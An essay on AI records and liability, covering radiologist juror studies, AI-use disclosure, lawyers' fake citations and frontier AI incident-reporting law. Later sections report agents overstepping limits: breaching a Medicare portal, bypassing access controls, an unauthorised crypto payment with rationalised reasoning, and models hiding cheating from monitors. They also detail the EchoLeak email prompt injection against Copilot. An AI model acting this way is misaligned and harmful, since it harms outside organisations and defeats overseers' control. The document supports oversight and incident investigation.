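The double-read figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* does not examine why. People may have given credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's result, would help separate these explanations.

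Under either explanation, saving the AI's output isn't enough to protect a careful radiologist. If a hospital keeps only the AI's warning and the signed report, someone who studied the scan twice looks the same as someone who glanced at it once after the warning. The software would have to save the radiologist's first opinion before revealing the AI's result, and record when the result appeared and when the radiologist looked again. A change between the first opinion and the signed report would also suggest to an investigator that the AI had influenced the radiologist.

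But a first opinion is easy to fake. A busy radiologist could enter "no bleed" for every scan within seconds and wait for the AI, much as doctors click through drug alerts, so the log would need to show how long the images had been open. Reading properly twice also takes longer, as Bernstein conceded in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

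### Radiologists who know the result will stay on file

Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, argues that radiologists now risk too much by disagreeing with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says this leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients.

One small study has directly tested whether a record changes what radiologists do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results they believed came from AI, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers told the radiologists before one of these sessions that the AI's results would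 not be saved, and before the other two that they would be. One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five.

Eight of the wrong results were false alarms. Without AI, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of those cases. This rose to 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would be deleted, and to 86.0% when they thought it would be kept and the software didn't mark the suspicious area. The paper reports the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% as statistically significant, but five radiologists each read eight X-rays, so the difference is about two of 40 readings. When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, radiologists also missed more cancers if they expected the result to be kept (33.0% against 26.7%), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

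Seeing a wrong result did far more harm than knowing it would be kept. But nobody could sue over these X-rays, and fear of a real lawsuit might have a larger effect.

Some hospitals already store AI findings permanently with the images, and some radiologists now add a sentence to their reports explaining why they rejected a false alarm. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes writing these explanations as low-value work that slows radiologists down and causes resentment. The explanations could be more useful in court, where a reason written that day should be more persuasive than one remembered two years later. The juror experiments haven't tested written reasons, but researchers could easily add one to the brain bleed story.

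### Trust in people who disclose

Most professionals who declare their AI use will never face a jury over it, and they may worry more about what clients and colleagues think. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

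*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples of the effect, all moderate. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor admitted grading with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. In a review of the paper, Glessmer (2025) notes that the students also trusted the professor less than one who had used a human teaching assistant, so handing the work to someone else doesn't fully explain the drop.

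Schilke and Reimann tried softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it, but trust still fell. Trust also fell when disclosure was compulsory, according to the journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*. Lawyers who disclose AI use because a court requires it may therefore still lose people's trust.

Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that disclosure reduces a client's trust in a lawyer by 20% and exposure reduces it by 40%. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. A lawyer whose citations are all correct probably faces a much lower chance than that,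 which may partly explain why so few disclose.

Other studies have found less consistent effects on trust. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. With so few readers, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites a study of advertising in which disclosure sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label didn't change readers' trust in the quality of a text but made the writer seem less qualified. For lawyers and doctors, who sell their expertise, seeming less qualified may do more damage than doubts about the text.

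### From a vignette to a verdict

Participants in the juror experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the whole record and deliberate. An expert for the radiologist might persuade them that the bleed was too faint for most doctors to notice, and an expert for the patient might point to it on a screen. Either expert's testimony could affect the verdict more than the AI's warning.

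Deliberation could also increase the effect. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from people like those in the first experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient about 56% of the time when nobody mentioned AI, and about 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed. An initial majority doesn't guarantee a verdict, but the calculation shows why the share of participants who sided with the patient in the second case, 72.9%, isn't the radiologist's chance of losing.

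The stories also involved patients who had come to serious harm. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a similar experiment about a legal decision, warns that people might judge responsibility differently after a good outcome or repeated errors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so the experiments may matter mainly by influencing lawyers' guesses about what a jury would do. A hospital's lawyer who has read them might offer more money to settle a case when there is an AI warning on file.

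### Records in actual cases

Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that malpractice law so far has few established precedents for how AI changes liability in a field like radiology. Lawyers and expert witnesses have provided more examples, and in several of them the lack of a record was itself a problem.

In a New York trust dispute in 2024, *Matter of Weber*, the expert witness Charles Ranson said he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not recall what he had typed, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024). Goldman's *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* recounts that when the court tried Copilot itself, it got slightly different numbers each time. A saved chat would have shown what Ranson asked and what Copilot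 answered. That might not have been enough, because the court had independently found him not credible, according to Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence*.

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found more than two dozen fake citations in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* recounts that the court had ordered them to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. They contested the order instead of explaining themselves, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1447* notes that they reportedly never answered the question about AI.

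The court fined Irion and Egli $15,000 each and made them pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) reprints part of the opinion). The penalty was far larger than the $5,000 in Mata, where Schwartz eventually handed over his chats. But Irion and Egli had also repeatedly misrepresented the facts of the case, so the difference can't be attributed to their silence.

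A litigant named Arora also left out a declaration of AI use in Canada's Federal Court. Associate Judge Kathleen Ring still found that AI was the only logical explanation for the non-existent cases he had cited, Canadian Lawyer reported.

These cases make missing records look more dangerous than they usually are. All three came to a judge's attention because somebody had noticed false citations or asked an expert how he worked. If a professional deletes the prompts and nobody asks for them, no court decision results. Records also don't always help the person who produces them. Schwartz's chats supported his claim of ignorance, but his undated screenshots made Judge Castel more suspicious.

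### Promises, shields and deletion

Deleting the AI's output would spare radiologists the penalty that mock jurors imposed, and perhaps some pressure to follow false alarms, but patients may not accept the deletion. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a survey about AI-assisted diagnosis of prostate cancer, found that every patient who responded wanted a record of the AI's output, and 110 of 130 wanted all its details recorded.

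Canada's Federal Court has instead promised not to hold a declaration of AI use against anyone, but that doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny. Schmitz reported that Justice Diner said in his video that the judges' law clerks, as well as the other side, can check declared material. A lawyer who declares AI use therefore invites extra checking that a lawyer who uses AI without declaring it avoids. Random checks of all filings would reduce that disadvantage.

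In June 2025 the court issued new guidelines warning that failing to declare AI use could lead to an order to pay costs, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that a threat of exposure can encourage disclosure, but only with strict enforcement.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients even though the doctors used them as intended. It also describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Doctors can reasonably object to being blamed for software they can't inspect.

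The proposed shield would do little for the radiologist in the experiments, though, because the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. The association also demands that AI companies disclose performance data, which is more relevant because it could give jurors the error rates that changed people's minds in the bleed case. But a radiologist who had overruled the AI would benefit only if its warnings were often false.

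## What carries over to incident reports for advanced AI

On June 19, 2026, an AI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the company didn't email the Australian government until September 10.

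No professional had signed for the agent's work, so there was nobody like LoDuca to question under oath. Australia depended on a foreign company to notice the breach, report it and keep the evidence. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York now require AI developers to report some failures, though the requirements differ greatly.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

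California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both cover developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Records required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI, to a national regulator | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Activity logs for at least six months, under other articles |
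| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Documentation of the incident |
| Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Documentation of the incident, for at least five years |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No activity logs |
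| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Similar incidents to California's | 72 hours | No activity logs |

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. California's narrower "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of a model if either kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

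Only the rules for high-risk AI require activity logs. Under the Code, developers should analyse the root cause of an incident, including the inputs and outputs that led to it, but they can't supply inputs and outputs they have deleted. California requires even less, since a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. SB 53 requires developers that publish redacted safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but not the logs those documents are based on.

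Article 73 helps preserve evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. In the wrong-dose case, this would stop the scribe's supplier from quietly replacing the model, but the nurse could still correct the medication list.

Article 73 probably has little to apply to until December 2027 at the earliest, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk AI until then. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for the article, and Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026.

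Developers are already adapting to the other rules. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments, so the quality of those investigations affects the assessments as well as individual incident reports.

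### The Medicare breach under these rules

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach doesn't look like a critical safety incident under California's law. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but it is unclear whether the Code covers an attack on a website outside the EU by an agent the company was running internally. Even if it does, the report would go to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty under the Code to pass it to Australia.

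The deadlines also start too late to shorten the longest delay. They generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find this one. Counting from August 12, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have required one by August 15. But a developer that searches its records once a year could meet both deadlines and still report an incident eleven months old.

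The email went to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, but the agency didn't confirm that the vulnerability existed until September 15, five days after the email. A reporting law should name an office that monitors its inbox, and should require the report to include the information needed to verify it, such as the agent's requests to the server and their exact times.

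Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but said "it can't be allowed to happen again".

The rules can also miss incidents that aren't break-ins. In 2026, AI agents filled a German wiki with content, and OpenAI later confirmed its role. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the Code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm don't cleanly cover this kind of incident.

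### EchoLeak

Software companies have long published short notices about security flaws, which are the closest thing to a routine public incident report. Such a notice may reveal little about an AI system, as the EchoLeak case shows. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and made it public in June 2025.

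An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

Microsoft's public notice gave the flaw an identifying number and a severity score, described it in one sentence as a form of "AI command injection", and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Aim Labs explained the attack in much more detail. But it tested Copilot from outside, so it could show that each defence had failed but couldn't see why.

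At least four things had to go wrong for this attack to work. A filter meant to catch malicious instructions let the email through, Copilot put an outsider's email alongside confidential files, the model treated the email's text as an instruction, and the software displaying the answer allowed information out. Under the framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, these failures include system and contextual factors, and the model's mistake would be a cognitive error. Preventing any one of them would have stopped the attack, so an investigator who named only one as "the cause" would leave out three other places to fix.

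| Question | Record that would answer it | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the filter pass the email? | The filter's version and its result for that email | Microsoft |
| Why did Copilot use the email? | List of items retrieved for the employee's question | Microsoft; perhaps the customer |
| What did the model receive? | The full assembled input | Microsoft, if anyone |
| What did the model write? | The original output, before the software displayed it | Microsoft; perhaps the customer |
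| Did any information leave? | Log of outgoing requests | Microsoft; the customer's network |
| Had a real attacker done this before? | The same records for every day the flaw existed | Whoever kept them that long |

The last question matters most to customers, and Microsoft's public notice gave them no way to check the answer. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw about five months after Aim Labs reported it. A customer with 30 days of logs could have checked only the last month of that period and would have had to take Microsoft's word for the rest.

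### Databases and deleted logs

Public incident databases can't fill this gap, because they rely mostly on what reporters have already found out. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that is even further from the evidence. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated. The accompanying explanation is based on a news article, and the reason it gives for not classing the event as an AI incident is that nobody has reported actual harm. This is a reasonable way to sort thousands of articles, but a mistake in an article would go straight into the database, and a failure that no journalist heard about wouldn't appear.

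The developer often has better evidence, but only for a limited time. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for companies that build its models into their software let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic told consumers that year that it would keep their chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Both companies offered some business customers zero data retention, and they revise their terms often.

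OpenAI could investigate the agent that broke into the Medicare portal because the agent was its own and it had kept records of the agent's runs. If the agent had belonged to a business customer with a 30-day retention limit, OpenAI would have deleted the evidence around July 19, more than three weeks before its security team recorded the breach. If the customer had zero data retention, OpenAI would have had nothing to search.

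A hospital might reasonably insist on zero data retention before sending patients' records anywhere. But the contract should then require the hospital to keep the logs itself, since otherwise nobody will have them.

### Waiting for companies to declare their failures

Few professionals declare their AI use when a rule leaves it to them, which is a reason not to rely on AI companies to declare their failures. OpenAI, however, has done better than the lawyers at Canada's Federal Court. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published six incidents in September under a new disclosure framework. Its public list had reached 19 by mid-October.

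The list also shows that even an honest company may fail to declare an incident, because it may have no idea what its agents did. A lawyer at least knows when he has used ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in October all happened in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another AI model was grading the agent's work and "marked some responses incorrect and others correct".

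Honesty may be a problem too. The Next Web cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks without saying anything.

For incidents involving advanced AI, outside testing is more useful than requiring another signed form. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on August 4, and Anthropic responded in October with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because AISI had run the tests, news of the failures didn't depend on Anthropic finding or admitting them.

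Counts of published incidents are as misleading as error rates based on disclosed briefs. A developer that lists no incidents on its website may have safer agents than OpenAI, or it may not have looked for incidents.

### Keeping the original transcripts

The case for keeping an AI's original output is even stronger for agents than for police reports. If the software's draft is gone, an officer or a doctor can still say something about what happened. There may be nobody who can describe what an agent did if its activity log, or transcript, isn't kept.

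Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. The transcripts had survived for about seven months, longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

The instructions in those transcripts matter as much as the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An investigator who read only the commands would see an AI attacking a company and miss that it might have thought the company was part of an exercise. The transcript alone might not reveal the configuration mistake, so the investigator would also want the network settings from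 that day.

Keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts can contain personal data. Developers could keep transcripts of agents with internet access or powerful permissions for a year and delete ordinary chats much sooner. They would have to guess which transcripts will matter, and they could guess wrong. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly believed that those tests had no internet connection.

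### Recording what the company was monitoring

Certified hospital software must record when someone turns off its audit log. The equivalent for an AI developer is a dated record of which systems it was monitoring, which tools it was using, and who made changes to the monitoring.

OpenAI said in a published report, covered in Fortune, that it had extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which comes from the runs in which it trains and tests models. If it finds twice as many incidents next year, its agents may have become worse, or it may simply be looking in more places. Outsiders couldn't tell which without knowing how much it monitored before.

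Anthropic has published some of this information about its own searches. It first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and this set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Because Anthropic gave the size of the first search and admitted the gap, readers can tell that the first three incidents were only those found in the transcripts it had searched.

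A record of what was monitored doesn't show that the monitoring works. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A developer could attach results like these to its incident reports, as a hospital might give jurors an AI's error rate.

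### Copies that the company doesn't control

A hash chain protects a log only if someone else holds a copy of its latest code. The 2026 incidents support having outsiders keep other records too, because the most useful outside records often existed by luck. SiliconANGLE reported that after the wiki incident, outside researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI didn't hold. A victim's server logs can serve the same purpose if the victim learns about the attack before deleting them.

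Outsiders can also reach a different conclusion when they see more evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of this report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

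Jurkovic and colleagues had read one internal report but didn't have the logs. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Such rights mattered in METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This is a decent compromise, because readers who can't check the evidence still know that it exists and that someone outside the company has seen it.

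METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner, as regulators did after the Flash Crash.

Giving outsiders copies of transcripts makes them a target for attackers, because transcripts may contain trade secrets, personal data or working attacks on real systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could reduce the risk by holding only the hash codes and demanding the transcripts after an incident. It could then prove that a transcript had changed, but it couldn't recover one that the developer had deleted.

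### Near misses and punishment

Pilots report mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA promises to waive some penalties. The new AI laws do little to encourage similar reports, since most require reporting only after harm has happened. The Code of Practice calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. If Microsoft was right that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, none of the deadlines in the table would apply to it. EchoLeak became public because an outside firm looked for flaws and had a commercial interest in publishing them.

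The existing protections are modest. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains, but that doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and protects some employees from retaliation if they raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

In September 2026, OpenAI began introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This could reveal problems that automated monitoring misses. But staff would be reporting to their own employer, like pilots reporting to their airline instead of to NASA. An independent body could take reports from engineers at every developer, remove the engineers' names and warn the other developers.

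Australia may soon be a test of how far punishment and reporting conflict. A review commissioned after the Medicare breach recommended considering criminal penalties for serious breaches of the planned rules. It also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. A company facing prosecution would have good reason to say as little about an incident as the law permits.

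But companies shouldn't get as much protection as pilots do. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude has nobody to notify, whereas Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its server because another attacker might have found it. Lawmakers could protect the engineer who reports a near miss and the company's analysis of its causes, while still requiring the company to tell the victim and hand over the relevant logs. The Patient Safety Act makes roughly this distinction for hospitals.

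### Where agents differ from doctors and lawyers

Random sampling is a poor way for an AI developer to find serious incidents, because it has a very large number of transcripts and the incidents may be extremely rare. The method suits a court better, since a court could reliably estimate the rate of citation errors by checking a random sample of filings. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four again, with no others as severe. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of including any of the four.

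Anthropic instead searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. Using Claude was probably the only practical option, but it means the evidence of Claude's good behaviour depends partly on Claude's judgement. Outsiders could test the method by planting a few hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

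A large volume of records is less of an obstacle when failures are common. Anyone who read ten randomly chosen runs from AISI's 43 would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one with unsanctioned actions.

Many agents also leave useful evidence that professionals don't, because they write out their reasoning as they work. In June an OpenAI model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but went on to treat the money as "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public.

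But the reasoning may not reflect why the agent acted. The model might have been going to use the wallet anyway and written a justification for it, much as doctors at the Birmingham hospital picked a convenient reason for overriding an alert. Training can make this problem worse: Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating instead. A developer that trains its models to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore make its own best evidence unreliable, and an incident report should state whether the developer did this.

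An investigator can't find out why the agent acted by asking it afterwards, because a new run would produce a new explanation rather than a memory. Changing the situation and running the model again is a better test. If the model still used the wallet in most runs after testers removed any hint that the money was abandoned, the written excuse probably wasn't the reason. Nobody can rerun a tired doctor's decision this way, so investigators of AI incidents have an advantage here, provided the developer has kept the model and lets them use it.

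Agents may also be able to affect the records of their own behaviour, so METR argues that developers should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.
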